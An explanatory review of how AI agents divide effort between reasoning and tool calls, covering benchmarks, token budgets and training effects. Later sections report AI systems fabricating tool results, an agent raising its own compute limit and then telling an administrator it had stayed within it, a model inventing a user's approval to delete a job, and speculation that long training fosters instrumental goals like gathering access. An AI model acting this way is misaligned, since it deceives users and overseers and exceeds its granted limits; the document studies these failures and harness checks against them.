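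Their theory doesn't establish the limit either. They calculate an upper bound on how many states a model's attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier text, could distinguish in one layer. For a model with GPT-4o's assumed dimensions, the bound is about 18,000 bits, while the hardest lists need about 44. They conclude that total capacity is not the problem and propose instead that attention becomes more diffuse as the text grows. More diffuse attention was associated with lower accuracy, but they estimate that the measured change accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the theory requires.

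The horizon can also lengthen, as it did from 20 steps for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 28 for the 70-billion-parameter one. According to the fitted formula, halving both of GPT-4o's error terms would raise its horizon from 22 steps to about 36. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) likewise found that models could carry out significantly more steps in one response when they wrote out their reasoning. It also gives some support to the architectural explanation, because a model that combined standard attention with another mechanism outperformed larger models that used standard attention alone.

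The puzzle experiment tested the effect of more thinking only to a limited extent. In one condition, the prompt included an extra sentence encouraging longer and more careful reasoning, which raised accuracy by about 1 point. The dedicated reasoning models ran at medium or default effort, so Guo and colleagues describe these models' horizons as lower bounds. The newest model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025.

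There is thus good evidence that these models should hand long, exact calculations to a program, but little evidence that future models will have to do so for calculations of the same length. A stronger model may need fewer tool calls for calculation, but it will still need one to look up the flight.

### Acting more or thinking more on the web

Web tasks are a better test of the information argument, because the agent has to visit pages to learn what they contain. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared extra interaction with extra thinking on WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of sites such as an online shop, a forum and a map. Their agent used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They tested it on 62 randomly chosen tasks and allowed up to 30 steps for each, although most need only about 6.

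The agent succeeded on 14.8% of the tasks when it chose actions without writing any reasoning, and on 23.8% when it wrote a short chain of thought before each action. Starting from the second version, Shen and colleagues tried three ways of spending more tokens:

- **More interaction:** when the agent declared the task finished, a prompt asked it to check the page and think again. It could then confirm its answer or continue acting.
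- **More thinking:** before each action, a prompt made the agent continue reasoning, up to four times.
- **More samples:** at each step, the agent proposed three, five or seven actions and took the most common one.

With repeated checks, success rose to at least 28%. Using a similar amount of compute for extra thinking or extra samples raised it by less than 3 points. With extra thinking, success levelled off at around 26%, and extra samples helped least despite using the most compute. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the new information each further step can give the agent, whereas longer thinking "simply reorganizes information that the agent already has".

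The direction of the results fits the argument, but the differences are small. Each task is 1.6% of the test set, so a rise from 23.8% to 28% means fewer than three additional tasks solved on average. When Shen and colleagues applied each method only once, checking again scored 26.1%, more thinking 24.8% and more samples 25.0%. The gap between checking again and more thinking is less than one task.

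The prompt to check again also doesn't isolate the effect of new information. In one example, the agent had stopped because an address book displayed the right address. After the prompt, it correctly identified the task as changing the address and clicked the button to do so. It had misread the task, and more thinking could have corrected that without another look at the page. Extra steps also had an advantage specific to this set-up. The agent could see only its three most recent observations, so revisiting a page could restore information it had lost.

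Asking the agent to check too many times sometimes led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones, and performance fell on the map tasks. Another check helps only if the agent can tell whether the new evidence should change its answer.

Gemma 3 is not a reasoning model, and prompting it to "wait" is a crude substitute for training a model to think at length. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of how much a current reasoning model would gain from more thinking on the same tasks. But with any model, no amount of reasoning about one hotel reveals the price of another.

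### Training with gradually longer episodes

Prompts can make an agent continue after it has stopped, but they don't teach it when to explore. Shen and colleagues therefore trained agents with different limits on the number of steps. They used a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps successful attempts and trains the model to repeat their actions.

With a limit of 5 steps, the agent learned quickly at first, but then got worse and often stopped too soon, even in tests that allowed many more steps. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly. It at first treated going back and clicking random links as good actions because they appeared in some successful attempts, which is another case of the credit assignment problem.

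Their method, Test-Time Interaction (TTI), starts training with short episodes and lengthens them. One schedule raised the step limit by one each round (10, 11, 12 and so on), and the other raised it quickly to its maximum (10, 20, 30, 30). The faster schedule scored 32.3% on the 62 tasks, and the slower one scored 29.5%. Shen and colleagues then trained agents on much larger sets of generated tasks and tested them on two full benchmarks, WebArena and WebVoyager, the second of which mostly uses live websites.

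| Training | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| TTI, from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

These larger tests are stronger evidence than the original 62 tasks. On WebVoyager, training with long episodes from the start made the agent perform worse than no training, while gradually increasing episodes to the same length gave the best result. What an agent learns evidently depends on more than the maximum episode length.

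The agent learned through TTI to keep looking when its first attempt failed. In one task, it had to find the baking temperature of an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. The trained agent hit a pop-up it couldn't close on the first recipe, found no temperature in the second, and returned to the list until it found a recipe that met every condition. Earlier in training, it had kept returning to the first recipe.

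Extra exploration could also hurt. On GitHub tasks, the success rate fell from 54.8% before training to 45.2% with TTI, while the agent with the 10-step limit reached 70.9%. The TTI agent sometimes searched the wider web instead of using GitHub's own filters, and was distracted by results that were often irrelevant to the question.

As the episodes grew longer, the agent took more steps but wrote less reasoning before each one. Nothing in the reward encouraged shorter thinking. Total reasoning could have risen or fallen, since more steps can offset shorter thoughts. But if thinking per step and interaction length were a single quantity, training that increased one should have increased the other. Thinking per step also shrank slightly in the earlier runs with fixed episode lengths, so longer interaction may not be the only cause.

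Thinking less at each step did not always help. One task asked for a GitHub repository created in 2022. The agent found one from 2021, wrote that it didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. Shen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning at each step might prevent such errors. They leave open how training should balance thinking and acting. Methods for choosing how long to think at each step address this problem directly.

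## Dividing one budget between thinking and acting

Thinking and tool calls share a context window, and both add to the bill and the waiting time. An agent that thinks longer before each action may have less left for acting, though the extra thinking can save at least as much as it uses by preventing mistakes. AI companies now offer settings that adjust both at once, and researchers have begun to measure how much thinking a tool call is worth.

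### Context, money and time

A thousand tokens of thinking take up as much of the context window as a thousand tokens of web page text, but the model's own output has a tighter limit. OpenAI's specifications page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000, so the model's own writing in one response can fill only about an eighth of the window.

Input tokens cost much less than output tokens. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the company's most capable model at $40 per million output tokens, $8 per million input tokens, and $0.40 per million cached input tokens. Thinking counts as output and observations count as input, so a 5,000-token search result costs the same as 1,000 tokens of thinking. But a tool call usually leads to another request, which contains the whole history again. Rereading 100,000 cached tokens costs 4 cents, as much as 1,000 tokens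 of thinking. If the history keeps earlier thinking, that thinking adds to the cost of each later request.

The time a tool call takes can be unrelated to the number of tokens it returns. A test suite might run for ten minutes and return only the word "passed", while a database might return 20,000 tokens in under a second. The test run would use almost none of a token budget, and the database query would use almost none of a time budget.

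### One setting for both lengths

Anthropic's main control, effort, has five levels, from low to max. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting affects every token Claude writes, including tool calls. At lower levels Claude thinks less, makes fewer calls and combines several operations into one call. At higher levels it thinks more readily and may make more calls. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that effort affects how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user.

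Raising effort therefore tends to lengthen both the reasoning and the interaction, but it doesn't fix the ratio between them. Anthropic describes effort as a signal to the model, not a strict budget. Even at high effort, Claude may skip thinking when it only has to process a tool result. In long agent tasks at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at high because the gains above that level are uneven.

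OpenAI offers a similar range of effort levels, from "none" to "max", though some models don't accept every level. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, don't accept "none". OpenAI describes higher effort as more complete thinking, while Anthropic's description explicitly includes the number of tool calls. Both companies' models also think more on harder tasks, so the amount of thinking at the same level can vary widely.

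Besides effort, developers set a firmer limit, the maximum number of tokens for each request to Claude, which covers both thinking and the answer. When thinking is interleaved, Anthropic lets the thinking allowance span a whole assistant turn, but *Steering thinking*, also from Anthropic, explains that the output limit applies separately to each request in a tool loop. An agent that makes more tool calls may therefore also think more. For example, an agent that makes ten calls in sequence to a developer's own tools needs eleven requests. With a limit of 64,000 tokens per request, it could write up to 704,000 tokens in total.

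Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that does cover the whole turn. The developer gives a total number of tokens for thinking, tool calls, results and answers, and the model sees a running countdown. In Anthropic's example, Claude has 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems:

| Request | New tool result | Claude's writing | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5,000 tokens | 95,000 |
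| 2 | 2,800 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 81,000 |

The budget counts each token once, even though the program resends the history with every request. Tokens of tool output and thinking count equally. They take up the same space in the context window but differ in price. The budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it to finish an action.

Effort and task budgets overlap in what they control. Anthropic sums up the difference as "effort tunes depth, and task budgets tune breadth", but effort also changes the number of tool calls, and Claude thinks less as its task budget runs down.

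Money is another unit that can measure both thinking and acting. Avilla (2026), in a guide for Anthropic's developers, describes a cap on what an agent can spend in one session. When the cost of its tokens reaches the cap, the agent pauses with its files intact. The cap counts the tokens the agent reads and writes at their respective prices, but not the time it spends waiting for a slow tool. The two lengths can also have separate limits. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints*, a specification for model APIs, has one limit for the tokens a model generates and another for the tool calls it makes.

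### When 900 tokens of thinking prevent two repairs

Suppose an agent has to update a calendar that contains conflicting records. It thinks briefly, writes the wrong time, and needs two more calls to fix the entry. With 900 more tokens of thinking, it would have noticed the conflict and gotten the entry right the first time.

Assume that for each repair the agent writes 250 tokens, including the thought before the call, and receives a result of 500 tokens. The agent has a cached history of 30,000 tokens and writes 50 tokens per second, and its tokens are billed at the OpenAI prices above.

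| Measure | 900 tokens of extra thinking | Two repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 900 | 500 |
| Tokens written or newly read | 900 | 1,500 |
| Tool calls | 0 | 2 |
| Money | 3.6 cents | 5.2 cents |
| Time | 18 seconds | 10 seconds, plus the time the tools take |

The extra thinking generates more tokens than the repairs it avoids, but it uses fewer total tokens, fewer calls and less money. It saves time only if the tools take more than 4 seconds per repair. The saving in money depends on the length of the history, because rereading it accounts for nearly half the cost of the repairs. With less than 10,000 tokens of history, the repairs would cost less than the thinking.

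The thinking also isn't certain to help. If all new tokens count equally, the agent should use 900 tokens on thinking to save 1,500 only if the chance of saving them is above 60%. This calculation leaves out any harm the wrong entry causes before the agent corrects it, such as someone missing a meeting.

### Running the same task both ways

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, estimate this chance from experiments. Their method has four steps:

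1. The software pauses a training task just before the agent thinks, and copies the history, the environment, the agent's memory and the remaining budget.
2. In one copy the agent gets a short thinking allowance for its next step, and in the other a long one. In several of the tests these are 128 and 1,024 tokens.
3. Both copies continue to the end of the task under the same rules.
4. The software compares the final results and the total processing each copy needed from that point on.

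If Y is the quality of the finished task and C is the total processing, each pair gives two numbers:

q = Y(long) − Y(short)

g = (C(short) − C(long)) / the larger of the two

A positive q means longer thinking improved the result. A positive g means it saved work overall, as in the calendar example. Judging the thinking by the next action alone could miss both effects, because a mistake may not cause trouble until several steps later.

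Yan and colleagues then train a small controller to predict q and g from what the agent has seen so far. In use, the controller doesn't run both versions. It calculates a score

U = q̂ + λĝ − p₁O − p₂H

and chooses long thinking if U is at least zero. The hats mark predictions, and λ is 0.05, so quality counts for much more than savings. O grows with the share of the remaining budget that the longer allowance would use. H is above zero only if choosing long thinking now would leave too little for even short thinking in every later round. The controller learns the prices p₁ and p₂, which start at 0.05.

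Suppose the controller predicts no change in quality but a 10% saving, which adds 0.005 to the score. With 4,000 tokens of budget and ten rounds left, O is (896 / 4,000) × (9 / 10), or about 0.2, and H is zero. At the starting price, the penalty is 0.01, so the score is negative and the agent thinks briefly. In the final round, both penalties are zero, so the agent thinks at length on the same prediction. With ten rounds left, it would also think at length if the controller predicted a quality improvement of 2 percentage points along with the 10% saving, because the score would then be 0.015.

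Using Google's Gemma 4 31B, Yan and colleagues compared this rule with versions of the same agent that always chose the short option or always chose the long one.

| Task | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stored as separate records | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory searched by similarity | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory kept as a running summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
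| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Simulated retail customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Competition maths | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

In programming, PORA solved 93 of 126 problems, one more than always choosing long, and used 50.6% fewer tokens (506,398 instead of 1,025,266). In maths, it solved 477 of 500 problems, two more than always choosing long, and made 31.2% fewer requests to the model (690 instead of 1,003).

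These two savings provide little evidence about trading thoughts for tool calls, because the controller is mostly choosing whether to try again. In the maths test, a "request" is a first draft or a revision, and the model has no outside tool. The short option is to accept the draft in maths, or to keep the first program without repair in programming. The programming test does return outside feedback, because the agent sees the results of public tests.

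The memory tasks are more relevant to the question because the agent has to find facts through tool calls. On separate records, always thinking long did no better than always thinking short. PORA beat both and used about 30% fewer tokens than always thinking long. On the running summary, always thinking long did best, by four questions out of 155. The questions fall into only five groups, each with a shared history, so even a consistent advantage could not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. PORA's gains were smaller with other models. It still led on two kinds of memory with Mistral Small, but it did slightly worse than both fixed choices with Phi-4.

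The training data was also limited. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across everyday apps, the final controller learned from ten pairs, and the quality of the result differed in only two of them. When Yan and colleagues replayed 6,245 decisions from those tasks, removing the budget prices changed only three of the allowances the agent received. At least in that setting, the trade-off with future steps barely affected how long the agent thought.

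In one AppWorld task, the agent still divided its thinking sensibly. It had to order everything on a shopping list in the user's notes app. It used short thinking for fifteen steps, including reading the list, and long thinking for five, mainly for late repairs and the final order. Hand-written rules also limited when the agent could choose long thinking, so this division didn't come from the controller alone.

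### Longer thinking and better plans

PORA chooses between only two allowances, so it can't show whether more thinking does harm beyond some point. Anthropic warns that the highest effort level can make Claude Opus 4.7 overthink some less demanding tasks.

An agent's performance depends on its plan as well as on how much thinking it is allowed. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) analyses why web agents fail. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of their attempts, often by repeating actions that made no progress. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor planning and to goals that were too distant.

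Planning with intermediate goals raised a Gemini agent's success rate by about 10 percentage points. Training the open Gemma 3 12B model with extra rewards for reaching milestones raised its success rate from 6.4% to 43.0%.

### Separate units for tokens and actions

An agent that divides its own budget needs a rough estimate of how much the rest of the task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. It distinguishes an internal budget, mainly the tokens a model generates, from an external budget, the resources its actions use up, such as money, time or stock.

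Their software first recorded an attempt with no budget limit. It then replayed the attempt up to each step and asked the model to estimate a range for the resources it still needed, or to judge the task impossible. Across four kinds of task, all five models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On attempts that eventually failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. A rule that stopped the agent once it judged a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed attempts, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

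Models that were good at the tasks were not reliably good at estimating how much budget they would need (the correlation was about 0.35). In software repair, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 71.9%, but its estimated range contained the actual amount only 30.3% of the time, compared with 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. A countdown like Anthropic's shows a model how much budget is left, but the model still has to estimate how much it needs.

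In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems at once with a single budget, set at 20% or 80% of what each model used without a limit. They calculated how many problems each model could have solved with the best division of the budget, based on its success rate when given each problem alone. The best division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other.

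Some gap was inevitable because the ideal division relies on hindsight, so the causes of the failures are more informative. Under the tight budget, models most often missed solvable problems because they had used too much of it on others, whereas under the looser budget they more often stopped after partial progress.

Neither benchmark measures thinking and acting on a common scale. *BAGEN* limits search tasks to 3,500 tokens but software repair to 160 turns. *R³-Bench* counts output tokens when the model has no tools, and counts actions when it does. Its action count leaves out thinking and routine file operations. Under such a budget, the 900 tokens of thinking in the calendar example would not count, so preventing two repairs would save actions and use none of the budget. Under a limit on output tokens, the same thinking would use more tokens than it saved. The same behaviour could therefore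 look wasteful on one test and efficient on the other.

### How a training limit shortens later thinking

A token limit used in training can also affect a model long afterwards. Reinforcement learning usually cuts attempts off at a fixed length to save computing power. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on maths problems under such limits, then allowed them more tokens when testing them. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME problems before training and after training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

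| Token limit in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Training greatly improved performance at the token limit it used, but the trained model then gained almost nothing from a higher limit. Training with a 4,000-token limit had a similar effect. It raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in tests with that limit but lowered it by 30.2 points in tests with a 64,000-token limit, where the average response shrank from about 27,300 tokens to 5,000.

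The reward explains much of this. An attempt that reached the limit without an answer earned zero, however promising its reasoning, so training favoured attempts that finished early. When Zavidnyi and colleagues trained on easier problems, which hit the limit less often, the loss at 64,000 tokens was only 6.8 points. Forcing an answer from each unfinished attempt during training largely removed the effect, but it also removed most of the gain at the training limit.

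When the software deleted the trained model's answer and made it continue thinking, up to four times, accuracy on AIME with 64,000 tokens did not improve, so the model had not simply learned to stop too soon. Shorter thinking reduced accuracy less on other tasks. The model trained with the 8,000-token limit lost 2.2 points on graduate-level science questions and 1.0 point on programming problems, while its average programming response fell from about 38,300 tokens to 8,300. Much of the original thinking on those tasks was probably unnecessary.

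These experiments concern only reasoning length. Limits on tool calls can similarly affect interaction length. For example, Shen and colleagues' web agent was trained with a limit of five steps and then stopped too soon in longer tests. A token limit on a whole trajectory with tools could affect either length, because a model can stay within it by thinking less, making fewer calls or requesting shorter results. If attempts with many calls run out of tokens most often, training would discourage calls even on tasks that need them.

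## When models invent tools or tool results

A model can report the result of a tool call it never made. In an example from *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a user asked the small chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a tool that did not exist to look up a restaurant. The model replied that it had used the tool and that the restaurant was at "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

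Tool results reach a model as text, and the model can write similar text itself. After fine-tuning, the Qwen3 model did this when it made up its program's output. A reliable count of tool calls therefore has to come from the harness's record of the calls it ran.

Invented results can also lead to real actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent working on a travel reservation. The agent said it could see the reservation page, but it had never taken the snapshot needed to see it. It then created two real Google Calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers and the status "confirmed".

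### The early case of o3

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. In *OpenAI's o3* (2025), an article on his site Interconnects, Lambert sees this as over-optimisation, in which training exploits flaws in the environment or the reward. In his earlier work, for example, a simulated cheetah that was meant to learn to run cartwheeled for speed instead. He speculates that OpenAI may have rewarded o3 for successful tool calls, and that its software may sometimes have accepted a fake call as real. A few such rewards could be enough to teach o3 to keep making fake calls.

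Lost context may have contributed too. If a user asked o3 how it had obtained a number, the model generally had to answer without its earlier thinking.

OpenAI's system card for o3, also from April 2025, reports that o3 gave false information at a rate of 33% on questions about people, compared with 16% for o1. o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, so it also answered more of the questions correctly (59% against 47%). This test measures what a model remembers, so it doesn't show whether o3 reports its actions truthfully.

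Some false reports look more like deception than confusion. The system card describes an Apollo Research test in which an agent raised its own limit from 100 computing credits to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo had strongly nudged the agent towards its goal. Halstead and Westover found that o3-mini sometimes claimed to have completed tasks beyond its abilities while its chain of thought showed that the deception was intentional. Models that knowingly misreport their actions probably need different training from models that can't tell thinking from acting.

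### When a guess earns the same reward

When GRPO rewards only the final answer, every token of a successful attempt gets the same credit, whether the tool result in it was real or invented. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times with a broken tool. In four attempts it invents a result, and two of these guesses happen to be right. In the other four it reports that the tool failed.

| What the model does | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
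|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a result and is right | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Invents a result and is wrong | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Reports that the tool failed | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |

Inventing a result has an average advantage of +0.58, so training makes it more likely and makes an accurate report of the failure less likely. If the tool works, and all four real calls succeed but only two of four inventions do, real calls average +0.58 and inventions −0.58. Training then favours real calls overall, though the two lucky guesses still get a positive advantage. The risk that training encourages invention is therefore greatest when tools are missing or broken, or when the model's guesses are nearly as good as the tool's answers.

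Masking doesn't cover an invented tool result, because the model wrote it. Unless the software catches the invention, training on an attempt that succeeds by luck also makes the model more likely to write the invented text.

How often a guess earns a reward depends on how well the software checks answers. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) scored 306 attempts by Gemini 2.0 Flash in two ways. A crude word-matching check accepted 63.4% of them. A validator that compared each attempt with the correct calls and their results accepted only 5.6%, because the model rarely ran its tools. Human annotators, who saw only descriptions of the tasks, also accepted eight attempts in which an agent described a plausible result without running anything. Gurram tested finished models, but a developer who used a similarly crude check as a training reward would reinforce fabrication.

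### The Reasoning Trap

Yin and colleagues tested whether making models better at reasoning also makes them invent tools more often. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, has two requests for each of 296 tools. In one condition, the model has no tools, and the user asks for a tool by name. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response is to say that the tool it needs is unavailable.

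DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses. It counted a response as a hallucination if the tested model claimed to have the tool, called it, made up a substitute or just answered the question. The table shows hallucination rates for eight pairs of models, with one model in each pair more reasoning-heavy than the other.

| Model and difference between versions | No tool: less reasoning | No tool: more reasoning | Irrelevant tool: less reasoning | Irrelevant tool: more reasoning |
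|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat or distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B, chat or distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off or on | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off or on | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, chat or thinking version | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, chat or thinking version | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
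| DeepSeek, V3 or R1 | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, chat or thinking version | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

All 16 comparisons go the same way. Yin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct themselves with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that involve no tools. Both hallucination rates rose as the model got better at maths, which overfitting to tool tasks can't explain.

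They also trained the same model on synthetic tool tasks using a method called ReCall, once with thinking before each call and once without. They then tried two remedies on the version trained with thinking.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
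| Trained to think and then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

A general loss of ability to follow instructions doesn't explain the increase either, because scores on two tests of that ability fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points.

### Is reasoning the cause?

Comparing training with and without thinking gives the best evidence that reasoning itself contributes to hallucination. But the model trained with thinking also learned the tool tasks much better, reaching a reward of 0.45 instead of 0.28. It may have hallucinated more because it had learned more thoroughly that such requests call for a tool. Comparing the two models at the same reward would help separate these explanations.

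The model was also never rewarded for saying "I can't do this" in training, because every synthetic task came with the tools it needed and every maths problem had an answer. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of rewarding only answers. The maths experiment had no version without thinking to compare against.

Comparing Qwen3 with thinking on and off avoids differences in training, because both settings use the same model. With no tool available, turning thinking on raised the number of questions on which the 8B model hallucinated from about 12 to 16 of the 296, and the 32B model's count from 15 to 26. These increases are small compared with the jump to 90.2% in the ReCall experiment. With an irrelevant tool available, the effect of thinking was large for the 8B model but only about 4 percentage points for the 32B model.

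Evidence from inside the models is suggestive at best. After maths training, the model's internal representations of maths questions stayed close to the original (above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical), while those of tool questions fell below 0.75 in some layers. Yin and colleagues interpret this as unintended damage from the training. But after the ReCall training, representations of both kinds of question shifted by similar amounts, and hallucination still rose sharply. A simple classifier using the model's late-layer activity distinguished hallucinated from correct responses with only about 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

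The differences between models are also much larger than most of the differences within pairs. Kimi K2's thinking version hallucinated on 4.4% of requests without a tool, compared with 34.8% for the older Qwen2.5 chat model. I think the results are good evidence that reasoning training can increase tool hallucination when nothing rewards the model for declining. They don't show that the increase is inevitable, and they cover only single requests, mostly to small open models.

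### Why the remedies fell short

Yin and colleagues warned the model in the prompt not to use tools it hadn't been given, but this barely helped. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) suggests this may be because the warning only forbade a behaviour, without offering an alternative. It tested prompts in a related situation, in which the tool exists but returns nothing usable, and the prompts that worked named something the model could do instead of answering.

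Preference training, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely, worked better. The preferred response admitted that the tool was missing or, when the tool was available, called it correctly. After this training, the model kept about half of its gain on tool tasks and a little over a third of its rise in hallucination. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but results from one method on one 7-billion-parameter model can't establish that.

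*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test of requests that need a capability the model lacks. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of them, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier Claude model. It also answered more factual questions correctly. Earlier models often wrote out fake tool calls and results, whereas Mythos Preview said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

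### False reports from 2026 models

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measures how often a model's final report contradicts what it did during training. On comparable tasks, this happened in 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. The classifier flags only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Mythos 5.1 also misrepresented files and tool outputs less often than earlier models in Anthropic's simulated tests.

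Rare failures can still be serious. In one internal case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval to delete a computing job. It made up a quotation in which the user gave that approval.

Fabrication rates are far higher when researchers break tools on purpose. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the DeepSeek model fabricated less than any other model tested, but it still did so in 27.2% of runs where a tool appeared to succeed but returned only part of the data. Most fabrication came from agents that retried a failing call at most once, then accepted a plausible fragment and continued.

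### Invented fields in Claude's edits

A model can also call a real tool with made-up fields. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes this problem in Pi, a coding harness whose editing tool takes a list of changes, each with the old text and the new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields the tool didn't define, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase", which older Claude models did not do. Pi rejected these calls because of the extra fields, although the edits themselves were correct in the cases Ronacher inspected.

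Ronacher could not reproduce the problem with a fresh request. When he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the earlier thinking halved the failure rate, though a single session isn't enough to tell whether the content of the thinking caused the failures. A strict mode, which prevents the model from generating any token that breaks the tool's declared format, eliminated the failures in his runs.

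His main hypothesis is that Anthropic trained these models in a harness like Claude Code, its coding product. Claude Code silently repairs many malformed calls, for example by dropping unknown fields. If the training harness did the same, a malformed call would get the same reward as a correct one. Claude Code's editing tool also has a simpler format than Pi's, so the model may be carrying over patterns that don't fit Pi's format. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one developer's tests and his reading of Claude Code's software. He did not test Fable, and the results predate Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

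### What a harness can check

A harness can catch many of these failures without another model's judgement.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The call names a real tool and uses only declared inputs | Invented tools and fields | A result reported without any call |
| The log shows that the call ran | Claims about calls that never happened | A call with the wrong inputs |
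| Values in the answer match the tool's results | Most invented values | Correct guesses and answers based on incomplete data |
| The outside world changed as reported | Bookings or edits that don't exist | Harmful side effects elsewhere |

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) argues for checking the names and inputs in tool calls. A model that has often seen a tool called "delete_file" might call "wipe_disk", which nobody provided. Methods that help a model choose among real tools don't check whether the tool it calls exists.

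The harness can also cause fabrication. Gurram tested 13 mostly older models and found that they reported tool results without making any call in 0% to 42.5% of attempts, depending on the model. The main cause was that the harness let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same completion, then accepted the answer without running the tool. A harness that stops generation at the end of each call would prevent this.

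A log can't show whether the model's thinking used a tool result. If a model works out in text that there are 88 necklaces and then runs a program that prints 88, it might have given the same answer without the program. One way to find out is to change the result and see whether the answer changes. Gurram did something similar by swapping one input before the tool ran, such as asking for Manchester's weather instead of London's. The share of failed attempts rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. But the validator failed any attempt in which the agent left the swapped input uncorrected, whatever it answered, so we can't tell from the increase how often agents relied on the result.

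## Whether longer training episodes make models pursue goals more persistently

Suppose a model trains on software projects that each last a week, and is rewarded only if the finished program passes its tests on the last day. An attempt succeeds only if the model keeps track of its goal, plans ahead and recovers when something breaks. It may also help to gather resources early, such as passwords, computing power or permission to change other people's files. Training reinforces whatever the successful attempts have in common, which may include all of these habits.

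The habits could carry over to tasks where nobody wants them. A model given a small job might keep trying after it should have stopped, or collect access it doesn't need. Researchers call aims such as gaining resources and staying in operation instrumental goals, because they are means to many different ends. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals.

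Longer training episodes might only make a model work longer at its current task, or they might also give it goals that outlast the task. *Artificial Id* (2026), a proposal for agents with a built-in drive, makes a similar distinction. An agent can pursue one objective for days and then end with it, or it can carry its state over into whatever it does next. The first kind of agent can still be extremely persistent during its task, so a model's persistence within a task is weak evidence that it has goals beyond that task.

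### The case for the worry and the doubts

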